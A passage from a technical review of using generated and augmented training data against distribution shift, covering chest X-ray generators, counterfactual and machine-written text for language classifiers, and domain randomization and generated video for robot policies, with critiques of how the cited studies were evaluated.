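Under the second premise, a generator without outside data can still help a classifier that learns poorly from the original images, as Kua and Song found. The chest X-ray result may be an example of this under distribution shift. Kulynych and colleagues attribute the success of Ktena and colleagues to outside information, including unlabelled images from the target. That is accurate for the skin photographs, but the X-ray generator used no NIH data, and the tissue generator used only data from the training hospitals.

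The fourth premise is convincing, but it applies to every remedy for distribution shift. A hospital without labelled cases cannot check whether stain jitter or a new training algorithm helps either, as Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust unverified gains from any method. Generated images may still deserve extra suspicion, because a generative model, unlike stain jitter, can put a tumour in the wrong place.

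The premise also leaves out evidence from other hospitals. If a method helps at many hospitals that took no part in its development, it will probably help at a new hospital similar to them. This evidence is weaker than a local test but stronger than validation on the developer's own patients.

### How many labelled cases a check needs

Kulynych and colleagues consider augmentation viable when a hospital has too few labelled cases to train a model but enough to test the augmentation, since testing takes fewer examples. For instance, a hospital may have hundreds of labelled cases when training would take thousands.

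A standard calculation shows roughly how many cases this takes. Suppose the hospital runs the old and new classifiers on the same m patients. Let b be the share of patients whom only the new classifier gets right, and c the share whom only the old one gets right. The gain in accuracy is d = b − c. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about

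m = 7.85 · (b + c − d²) / d²

For a gain of three percentage points, d is 0.03. The answer depends on how often exactly one of the two classifiers is right.

| Patients for whom exactly one classifier is right | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 430 |
| 10% | about 860 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |

Hundreds of cases can therefore be enough if the classifiers mostly agree. With 300 cases and 10% disagreement, the hospital could reliably detect only gains of about five points or more. Testing each classifier on a separate set of patients would require many more patients, about 2,600 per classifier to detect a difference between accuracies of 80% and 83%.

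These numbers apply only to independent cases, so a thousand patches from ten patients do not count as a thousand cases. The hospital also needs a separate set of cases to choose the mixture of real and generated images, or the test will favour the chosen mixture.

Testing augmentation is much harder for rare diseases and small groups. Sensitivity for skin cancer is measured only on patients who have it. If they make up 2% of a clinic's patients, the clinic has to examine 43,000 people to find 860 of them. To check the result for men and women separately, it needs enough cancer cases in each group. A small validation set can therefore show whether augmentation helped patients overall, but often can't show whether it helped the under-represented patients it was meant for.

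### RoentGen-v2 at four outside sites

A newer X-ray study provides evidence from more sites. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 67,000 chest X-rays from one Boston hospital to create a generator called RoentGen-v2. Each prompt gives the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.

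To enlarge the training set, they combined each summary with both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups, and varied the age by up to five years. They then used existing classifiers to check whether each image matched the requested sex, race and age. After up to three retries, 9.4% of the prompts still failed, nearly all because of race. The final set has 565,154 images, with about 156,000 each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 98,000 for Asian patients, the smallest group in the original data.

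They trained a DenseNet-121 in four ways and tested it on new patients from the Boston hospital and on four outside collections. The table gives AUC averaged over eight labels. The last column gives results for the network trained first on generated images and then on real ones.

| Test images | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (training hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
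| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH, Maryland | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| Alicante, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Training on generated images first, then real ones, gave the highest AUC at every site. At the four outside sites, it raised AUC by 0.032 to 0.065 over training on real images alone, and all four gains were statistically significant. Mixing the generated and real images helped at three of these sites but had no effect in Hanoi. The order of training therefore mattered, at least for this network.

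The effect on fairness was less uniform. Moroianu and colleagues compared groups defined by sex and either race or age. The AUC gap between the best and worst groups shrank by 16% on average at the outside sites, but in Alicante it grew from 0.295 to 0.315, even though every group's AUC rose. They also measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. In Alicante, the difference in this share between groups fell from 60.3 to 49.0 percentage points, which is still very large, even though the AUC gap grew.

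The study has labelled target data from four hospitals, though a computer program extracted the disease labels from radiology reports, and some may be wrong. If hospitals were a random sample from one population with normally distributed gains, the 95% prediction interval for the gain at a fifth hospital would be about −0.005 to 0.105. A gain is likely, but a hospital unlike these four would still need its own test.

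The requirement for outside information is harder to assess. The generator was fine-tuned only on Boston images, so that stage included no images from the outside hospitals. Its other source of information was Stable Diffusion's pretraining on web images, which may have included some X-rays. The classifiers that filtered the generated images were also trained on real X-rays. Much of the gain could come from regularization or longer training.

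Stronger baselines could help separate these explanations. The study describes no augmentation in the classifiers' training, so it has no counterpart to the colour changes that explained most of the gain on tissue slides. It also has no network pretrained on augmented real images for an equal number of steps. Another baseline could be pretrained on real X-rays from elsewhere. For the test on NIH images, for instance, this could be the public Stanford collection of more than 200,000 X-rays with machine-extracted labels.

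### A later study without an unseen hospital

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) reported gains of a similar size in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*. They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to CheXpert by training a small set of added weights, then generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label. The table gives AUC, averaged here over the seven classifiers they tested.

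| Test images | Real only | Real and generated | Generated only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.808 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.784 | 0.826 | 0.807 |

Adding generated images raised the average AUC by 0.028 to 0.041. But Rehman and colleagues split each collection into training, validation and test parts, and the networks in the first two columns trained on real images from all three collections. So although the study covers three sites, those results don't measure performance at a new hospital.

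The last column comes closer because the generator was trained only on CheXpert. However, the main classifiers started from CXR-CLIP, which was pretrained on chest X-rays and radiology reports, so the Boston and NIH images may not have been entirely new to them.

Another surprising result is that training on generated images alone beat training on real images from all three collections, even on test images from those collections. In the RoentGen-v2 experiment, training on generated images alone lowered AUC at the training hospital. One difference is that Rehman and colleagues generated the same number of images for each label, which may have helped with rare conditions. Training on real images resampled to the same label frequencies would be a simple test of this.

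They also report that the AUC gap between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010 for one classifier as the share of generated images rose from 0% to 100%. Their main fairness table is weaker evidence because it compares two classifiers trained with generated images against five other models, and differences between the models could account for part of the smaller gaps.

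## Rewritten and machine-written text for language classifiers

Text classifiers pick up spurious features too. A classifier trained on film reviews may learn to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones, which doesn't help it classify reviews of household products. Most of the image methods change an example's setting and keep its label. In counterfactual augmentation of text, someone instead edits an example until its label changes and leaves everything else alone, so the designer doesn't need to know which features are spurious.

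### Editing a review until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise 2,440 film reviews from the website IMDb. The workers had to turn a negative review into a positive one or the reverse, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Here is an invented example:

- Original, negative: "This horror film about a lighthouse keeper has a clumsy script, and the ending bored me."
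- Revised, positive: "This horror film about a lighthouse keeper has a clever script, and the ending thrilled me."

In the original reviews, "horror" and "script" may appear mostly under the negative label. In this pair, these and all the other words the editor left alone appear once under each label, so none of them predicts the label any longer. Kaushik and colleagues found that a linear classifier trained on the original reviews gave large weights to "horror", "script" and "romantic", but these words stopped being predictive when they trained it on both versions.

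They compared training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revisions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the linear classifier and for BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text.

| Test set | Linear, originals only | Linear, with revisions | BERT, originals only | BERT, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 88.5 |
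| Revised film reviews | 54.3 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The large gains on revised film reviews are weak evidence of robustness, because the same group of workers edited the training and test reviews. The results on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing. Training with the revised reviews helped in 14 of 15 comparisons there, across five classifiers and with training sets of equal size. Performance on the original film reviews fell slightly.

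### Sentence pairs and the cost of an edit

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When BERT was trained on 8,300 pairs, including revised pairs among them lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5% and raised its accuracy on revised pairs from 55.4% to 67.1%. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on sentence pairs from other sources.

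Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran that test on MultiNLI, which draws its pairs from ten sources of text. They used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. Adding the 6,600 revised pairs to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs worked just as well. This may be partly because minimal edits repeat most of the original wording. The set with revisions had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

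The value of paying people to edit existing examples depends on what else the money could buy. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in it, citing evidence that writing a new example takes about as long as editing an old one.

### When editors change only one of the features that matter

Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how careful edits can make a classifier worse. In a sentence pair, for example, the second sentence can contradict the first, "Two dogs are running on a beach", through the action ("Two dogs are sleeping") or the number ("Five dogs are running").

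An original training set has 100 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first and 100 in which it contradicts the first, 50 with a wrong action and 50 with a wrong number. An editor builds another set by changing the action in each pair where the second sentence follows. The table shows how many errors two possible classifiers make.

| Classifier | Original set | Edited set | 100 new pairs with a wrong number |
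|---|---|---|---|
| Compares actions only | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Compares actions and numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the edits to a sentence about dogs on a beach change only the action. A classifier can then predict the labels in the edited set by comparing actions alone. The number of dogs and the beach both stay the same when the label changes, so training gives the classifier no reason to treat the number as relevant and the beach as spurious. Joshi and He showed that in a linear model, every unedited feature loses its weight, whether or not it matters. They proved that this can make the error under shift larger than it would be without any edits, if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

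To test this on real edits, they sorted the SNLI revisions by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type. The baseline was trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on revisions of each type.

| Training set | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
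| With replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| With inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each type of edit improved results on edits of the same type and worsened them on the other types shown here. Results varied by up to five points between runs, so some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, but the 14-point loss on negations is not.

The losses do not always occur. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, training with replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Edited examples made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, so the model could still learn the other features from the ordinary examples.

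Training on revisions with all types of edit combined left BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI about the same (60.2%, against 59.7% with ordinary pairs) but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Better pretraining may already provide what a network would learn from the edits. The edits also made negation words even more common in contradictions, which strengthened a spurious feature. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

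When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. They suggested using generative models to produce more diverse edits.

### Language models as editors

In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to flip the label of each training example by changing a few important words. They trained RoBERTa-large on Kaushik and colleagues' data and averaged three runs. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four outside sentiment datasets and over two hard subsets of MultiNLI. The random edits keep the label and either replace words with synonyms or insert, delete or swap words.

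| Added to training | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 73.6 |
| Random word edits | 90.4 | 71.0 |
| Human counterfactuals | 88.9 | 71.6 |
| Machine-written counterfactuals | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| Full SALAD method | 92.2 | 74.5 |

The machine-written counterfactuals did about as well as the human-written ones on sentiment, but random word edits did slightly better than both. The machine-written counterfactuals lowered accuracy on sentence pairs by almost five points. Bae and colleagues made no counterfactuals for the neutral class, which could explain part of the drop.

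The full method uses the same counterfactuals and also makes a copy of each sentence with some unimportant words masked. It trains the network to represent the sentence as more similar to this copy than to the counterfactual. This gave the best results on both tasks, although the gain over plain training on sentence pairs was only 0.9 points, with no spread reported.

Sentence pairs are also hard for language models to edit. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, had three models write counterfactuals in six languages. The edits changed a classifier's prediction in 73–92% of cases for news-like topics but only 34–51% for sentence pairs. A prediction may stay the same because the edit failed or because the classifier missed it, so these rates don't directly measure how many labels are wrong. But Wang and colleagues conclude that flaws in the edits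 limited how much training on them improved accuracy and robustness.

Edited text can also be used to test a classifier rather than train it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns that might be spurious, such as the word "never" in contradictions. GPT-4o then removes a pattern from real examples without changing their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. This test confirmed nine of ten candidate patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Using the confirmed patterns to balance real training examples raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set where shared words between two sentences are misleading.

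### Writing new examples

Language models can also write new text. *Use Random Selection for Now* (2024) found that new examples usually helped most on out-of-distribution data, while paraphrases helped most on data like the training set. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) trained a small model on generated sentence pairs from many domains. On 11 tasks absent from the training data, the model did around 7% better than when it was trained on the best existing training set.

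In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write training data for hate speech classifiers. They gave eight models descriptions of 2,285 imaginary speakers and asked them to write each speaker's positive and negative views of 34 groups of people. Six models, including four of the original eight, then voted on whether each text was hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful.

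They tested detectors on four outside datasets, three written by people and one, HateBenchSet, written by language models. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hateful texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. The last column averages the scores on the three human-written datasets. The first four detectors had already been trained on hateful or toxic comments.

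| Detector | HateBenchSet, before and after | Human-written sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 → 86.8 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 78.1 → 87.1 | 69.1 → 69.8 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 → 87.8 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 → 87.1 | 77.1 → 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.8 | 68.2 → 75.9 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the average over all four datasets rose significantly for every detector. But most of the gain for the four existing detectors came from HateBenchSet, which covers the same 34 groups as the training set. These detectors gained at most two points on human-written text. This pattern resembles the problem of training and testing with the same image generator. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, gained as much on human-written text as on generated text.

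Variety helped here too, as Joshi and He would expect. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight models instead of one to write the texts raised the average F1 score by about four points.

### Using the writing model as the classifier

A language model that can write a hateful post on request can also classify posts as hateful or not, whereas Stable Diffusion isn't normally used to label images. A classifier trained on a language model's output therefore has to be compared with the model itself. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, which Bae and colleagues left out. Two of the language models that Zhang and colleagues used to generate text did better than DeBERTa-v3, the best of the small networks that had no hate-speech training before being trained on generated text.

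| Classifier | HateBenchSet | Average of human-written sets | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on generated text | 88.9 | 73.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 89.2 | 76.6 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 87.8 | 78.5 | 80.8 |

The small network's advantage is speed. It classifies 520 texts per second on one graphics card, 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 in the same study. Stronger language models are also not always better classifiers on these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 73.1, largely because it scored 48.0 on one dataset. That low score may be due to a difference between how the model and the people who labelled the dataset distinguish hateful text from merely offensive text.

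A model can also become a better classifier by training on a set that includes texts it wrote. Llama-3.1-8B wrote more of the texts than any other model, and training on the final set raised its average score from 70.7 to 78.4. The six judges and the other models that wrote texts added information it lacked.

On newer topics, such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, a trained model beat all the prompted ones. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples about these topics, and training on them raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.0 to 76.7, while GPT-4o-mini scored 69.8. But their scores for the prompted models are doubtful. They write that Gemini 2.5 Flash found 1% of the hateful posts about the Capitol riot, which would limit its F1 score to 2, yet their table gives 41.4.

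Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, argue for using large models to write training data for smaller ones. Llama-3 70B wrote up to 200 examples per label in 11 languages, and smaller models trained on these beat it by about ten percentage points on average. In recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant, the smaller models led by up to 40 points in languages with little training data. But in sentiment classification, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa never clearly beat Llama-3 70B, and trailed it by five points in English and German. The comparison favours generation, because Llama-3 70B had ten real examples in its prompt when it wrote but none when it classified. The test sets were ordinary, so the study doesn't measure robustness to shift.

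The models that wrote the training text may themselves have been trained on the test data. SST-2 and MultiNLI, two of the sources of test data for SALAD, had been public for years before OpenAI trained the model that wrote the counterfactuals. This leakage could help a classifier trained on the model's text, and would help the model more directly if it classified the test examples itself. The main experiments in SALAD and PersonaHate do not control for it. Test examples written after the models' training data ended would avoid the problem, but the newer topics in PersonaHate don't qualify, because masks and the Capitol riot were in the news years before its writing models appeared. Zhang and colleagues also used HateXplain, one of their human-written test sets, to choose how many of the six votes make a text hateful.

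## Randomized simulation and generated video for robots

In robotics, randomized simulation is the hand-designed form of augmentation, and generated video is the generative form. A physical trial in a new room is harder to contaminate than a text benchmark, because its outcome doesn't exist until someone runs it. Both methods have worked in physical trials, but there have been few of these, and the researchers usually chose the settings themselves.

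### Training on scenes that look nothing like reality

Practice in a simulator is cheap and safe, and provides exact labels. But simulated images differ from camera images, so a network trained on one simulated scene often fails on a real one. Domain randomization varies the simulation so widely that real images may look to the network like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a network that locates an object on a table from a single webcam image.

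Let ξ be a full set of simulator settings and Ξ the distribution they come from. The general objective, as given in *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is an average over settings:

max over θ of E_ξ∼Ξ [ E[R(τ)] ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, τ is one run in a simulator with settings ξ, and R(τ) is that run's reward. For locating an object, the reward is minus the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Worst-case methods, such as that of Volpi and colleagues, would instead look for the settings with the lowest reward.

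For each training image, Tobin and colleagues did the following:

1. They put the object on a simulated table at a random position, with up to ten other objects as distractors.
2. They gave every surface a random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.
3. They varied the number, position and direction of the lights.
4. They placed the camera at random within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and changed its field of view by up to 5%.
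5. They rendered the scene and trained the network to predict the object's coordinates.

A real wooden table is not a checker pattern, so real scenes were not strictly inside the randomized range. As with the coloured shapes, the hope is that a network that has seen enough variation will learn to ignore it. Accuracy on real images was much worse with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures and lighting.

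### How accurately it located real objects

Tobin and colleagues tested the detectors on 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each of eight geometric objects. The average error was about 1.0 cm for objects standing alone, 1.2 cm with distractors and 1.6 cm for partly hidden objects. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so randomization did not fully close the gap between simulated and real images. The next table gives the error in centimetres from a separate comparison in which they left out one kind of variation.

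| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Distractors in the training images mattered most, but only when the test images also contained them. This would be expected if randomization helps mainly with the variation it includes.

Most of the experiments started from ImageNet weights, but with enough simulated images, detectors trained from scratch did nearly as well. Those detectors were trained without any real photographs, so leakage from pretraining can't explain the results. The designers did use some knowledge of the target, since they fixed the table's height and placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood.

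Model selection is a bigger concern. Tobin and colleagues tried six combinations of settings in each experiment and reported the best network. The best detector for a cone standing alone was trained from scratch, while the best one for a cone among distractors started from ImageNet weights. This suggests that they probably chose each network by its error on the test photographs, which would make the reported errors a little too low.

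The detectors were accurate enough for a robot to use. With the two most consistent ones, the robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. With a detector for a can of Spam, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts among groceries the detector had not been trained on.

### When the range is too wide

Changing a table's texture doesn't affect the label for an object's position, but randomizing the physics can change which action is best. Suppose a robot has to hold a paper cup that weighs 2 newtons between two fingers. If μ is the friction coefficient, each finger must press with at least 1/μ newtons. If μ varies between 0.4 and 0.6 in training, 2.5 newtons per finger is always enough. If the designer widens the range to between 0.1 and 1, a robot that can't tell how slippery the cup is must press with 10 newtons per finger to be sure of holding it, which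 might crush it.

*BayRnTune* (2023) describes the same dilemma in general: too narrow a range gives a policy (the program that controls the robot) that is not robust, and too wide a range gives a conservative one. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a walking humanoid's error in following a forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. Its errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

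Training in randomized simulators can reduce performance only slightly if the robot has time to adapt. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, for a finite or sufficiently smooth class of simulators, the trained policy's total loss relative to the best policy grows more slowly than the length of the task. This is plausible for a policy with memory, which can estimate from the first few steps how slippery a cup is.

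*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) proposed optimizing the randomization range for performance in the real environment. This uses the target domain, so it is no longer domain generalization. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises measuring the important physical properties first and randomizing what remains uncertain. This is similar to targeted augmentation and also depends on knowing what will vary.

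### From generated video to robot actions

Simulators have trouble with liquids and cloth, and someone has to build every scene. Video generators have learned from many recordings of such things, but a video does not contain the motor commands that a policy needs for training. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, proposed a way to recover them:

1. They fine-tuned a video generator, WAN2.1, on recordings of the robot, so that it learned how the robot looks and moves. They changed only a small set of added weights, to preserve what the generator had learned from internet video.
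2. They gave it a photograph as the first frame and an instruction, such as to pour water, and it generated a clip of the robot carrying out the task.
3. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the same recordings, took two frames of the clip and estimated the actions that led from one to the other.
4. They trained the policy on the clips and the estimated actions.

The main experiment used a Fourier GR1 humanoid robot and 2,884 recordings of people steering it by remote control. All the recordings showed the robot picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. For each new task, Jang and colleagues generated 50 clips and trained GR00T N1, an existing robot model, on generated clips alone. The baseline was the same model trained on the real recordings.

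| Test | Tasks | Real recordings | Generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviours in the laboratory | 14 | 11.2% | 43.2% |
| Familiar and new behaviours in ten new environments | 13 | 0.0% | 28.5% |

The new behaviours in the laboratory included opening a microwave, ironing a shirt and using a vacuum cleaner. In the new environments, six tasks were variants of picking and placing, such as putting a pear in a basket, and seven were new, such as using a whisk. NVIDIA's project page, *DreamGen* (2025), describes 22 new verbs in ten new environments, but the paper reports testing most of the new behaviours in the old laboratory.

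Jang and colleagues photographed the new environments to get first frames for the clips, so this is domain adaptation. They call the transfer zero-shot because they collected no robot recordings there. The setup is realistic, since a robot's owner can easily photograph a kitchen, but it does not test a policy in a room nobody has prepared it for.

The generator had probably seen many videos of people pouring and ironing, so the new behaviours weren't new to it either. Teaching a robot from those videos is still an achievement. But the baseline had no examples of the new tasks, so the comparison shows only that generated clips are better than having no examples. For the six familiar behaviours, a fairer baseline would be the real recordings with edited backgrounds, similar to the diffusion editing of photographs.

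### How much real data the clips replace

Jang and colleagues also added generated clips to small sets of real recordings of the tasks being tested. The table gives GR00T N1's scores in percent on three kinds of robot. The small sets had 10 to 25 recordings per task. The full sets had 100 per task, except those for the SO-100, a cheap robot arm, which had 40 to 50.

| Robot | Small set | Small set and clips | Full set |
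|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, four tasks | 37 | 46 | 69 |
| Franka arm, three tasks | 23 | 37 | 57 |
| SO-100 arm, two tasks | 21 | 46 | 38 |

On the first two robots, adding clips helped less than adding more recordings. The clips did not help every policy on every task. With Diffusion Policy, a smaller model trained from scratch, the hammering score fell from 35% to 15%.

A simulated kitchen with 24 tasks allowed many more trials. With 30 recordings per task, adding 240,000 generated clips raised the success rate from 17.4% to 23.3%. Adding 70 more recordings per task instead of the clips raised it to 32.1%. Generating the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics cards.

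The generator also needs enough real training data. *FOCA* (2026), by another group, fine-tuned DreamGen's generator on 40% of its robot data and got clips with hallucinated events. Its example clips from fine-tuning on all the data were successful.

### Generated video in 2026

Later methods check the clips or control them more closely. *VeriTouch* (2026) screens generated images and touch signals before inferring any actions. In *GeniWorld*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did not have to infer actions, because they either replayed recorded ones in an edited scene or had a person steer the robot inside the generated video.

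In one study, adding 130 generated video demonstrations to 25 real ones per task raised success over four tasks from 40.8% to 69.0%. The benefit depended on what the generated clips varied. When objects stood in unfamiliar positions, adding clips with varied positions gave 62.5% success, and adding clips with varied surroundings gave 42.5%. With unfamiliar clutter on the table, clips with varied positions gave 38.8%, and clips with varied surroundings gave 63.8%.

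In the most recent comparable study, *Grounded-Dreamer* (October 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues used no human demonstrations. They rebuilt the objects in a simulator from a few photographs, collected 100 to 150 simulated runs per task, and fine-tuned a video generator and an inverse dynamics model on these runs. They then used an image editor to make first frames with varied backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting, generated clips from those frames, and inferred the actions. Finally, they replayed the actions in the simulator and kept only the runs that completed the task.

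The experiment compared 50 of these runs with 50 human demonstrations on seven tasks, such as pressing a button and slicing a sausage. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged here over the tasks. π0.5 is a large pretrained robot model.

| Policy | Training data | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Human demonstrations | 53.6 | 4.3 |
| Diffusion Policy | Generated | 42.9 | 36.4 |
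| π0.5 | Human demonstrations | 63.6 | 16.4 |
| π0.5 | Generated | 55.0 | 48.6 |

(The paper's text gives 7.1% instead of 4.3%, but 7.1% does not match its results for the individual tasks.) Human demonstrations were better in familiar conditions, but generated data were far better under shift. These demonstrations are a stronger baseline than DreamGen's because they showed the same tasks.

However, Jiang and colleagues used an image editor to vary the backgrounds and lighting in the generated data but not in the human demonstrations, so the result does not separate the effect of generated motion from the effect of varied scenery. Their simulation-only baseline averaged 4.3% and 8.6% for the two policies in familiar conditions, but it used raw simulated images, so it does not test domain randomization.

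Wrong actions in the training data greatly reduced performance. When half of the training runs had failed the replay test, π0.5's average in familiar conditions fell from 55.0% to 24.3%. Part of the drop may come from having fewer good runs.

*RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) used a larger set of generated data, about 800 hours. Training on it before fine-tuning raised π0's success rate from 94.4% to 96.1% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and from 53.6% to 79.4% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with changed conditions. This training also helped on four real tasks. The paper notes that these comparisons do not separate the effect of the data's quality from the effects of its quantity or the extra training.

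A video model can also control the robot directly instead of generating training clips. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) does this with DreamZero, which predicts video and actions together. A policy trained on a generator's output now has to be compared with the generator itself, just as a text classifier trained on a language model's output has to be compared with the language model.

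### What ten or twenty trials can show

Robot studies often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting because people have to reset the scene after each one, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). Jang and colleagues ran ten per task on the humanoid, and Jiang and colleagues ran 20.

Take the task of picking up an object in Jiang and colleagues' shifted conditions. With generated data, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 20 trials, or 45%. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, has two limits:

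- The lower limit is the success probability at which nine or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. This is 23%.
- The upper limit is the probability at which nine or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. This is 68%.

With human demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, which gives an interval from 9% to 49%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about a third of the time. The evidence is much stronger across all seven tasks combined, with 68 and 23 successes in 140 trials each and intervals of roughly 40–57% and 11–23%. These calculations assume independent trials, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that trials can be correlated through a shared setup or operator, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

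DreamGen's scores are also hard to interpret because Jang and colleagues gave partial credit. A robot that picked up the bottle but did not pour earned half a point, so the score of 55% for pouring water could mean anything from one to five completed pours in ten trials. Graded scores measure progress, and a user may care only about completed tasks. But they do make each trial more informative. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference that takes 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail scores took 18 with graded ones.

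The same survey notes that for new objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. This also applies to new tasks and rooms. DreamGen's average gain across the 14 new behaviours in the laboratory was 32 points, and every task improved. The tasks weren't a random sample, but if they had been, the 95% interval for the average gain on similar tasks would be about 18 to 46 points, which would rule out chance as the explanation for the whole gain.

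### Who chose the rooms and who kept score

Jang and colleagues chose the tasks and the ten environments, wrote the instructions for the generator, photographed the first frames and set the scoring rules. They randomized the objects' positions but do not report blinding the people who scored the trials. Jiang and colleagues chose both the variation in their generated scenes and the shifted conditions of the test. In both studies, the researchers could have favoured tasks that their generator handled well, even unintentionally.

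A single laboratory can run blind tests of its own robot policies. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study from the Toyota Research Institute, evaluators did not know which policy was controlling the robot. The policies ran in random order from matched starting positions, so a change in the light, for instance, would not favour one of them. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) used a similar procedure for five policies in 420 trials. The operator saw only anonymous labels, and before scoring, the researchers excluded five layouts that they couldn't reproduce reliably.

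*RoboArena* (2025) also doesn't let the developers choose the setting. Evaluators at seven academic institutions pick their own tasks and places, then run two anonymous policies one after the other and say which did better. The first ranking covered seven policies and used 612 comparisons. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that all the comparisons used one type of robot arm, and that letting evaluators choose freely makes it hard to study one kind of change at a time.

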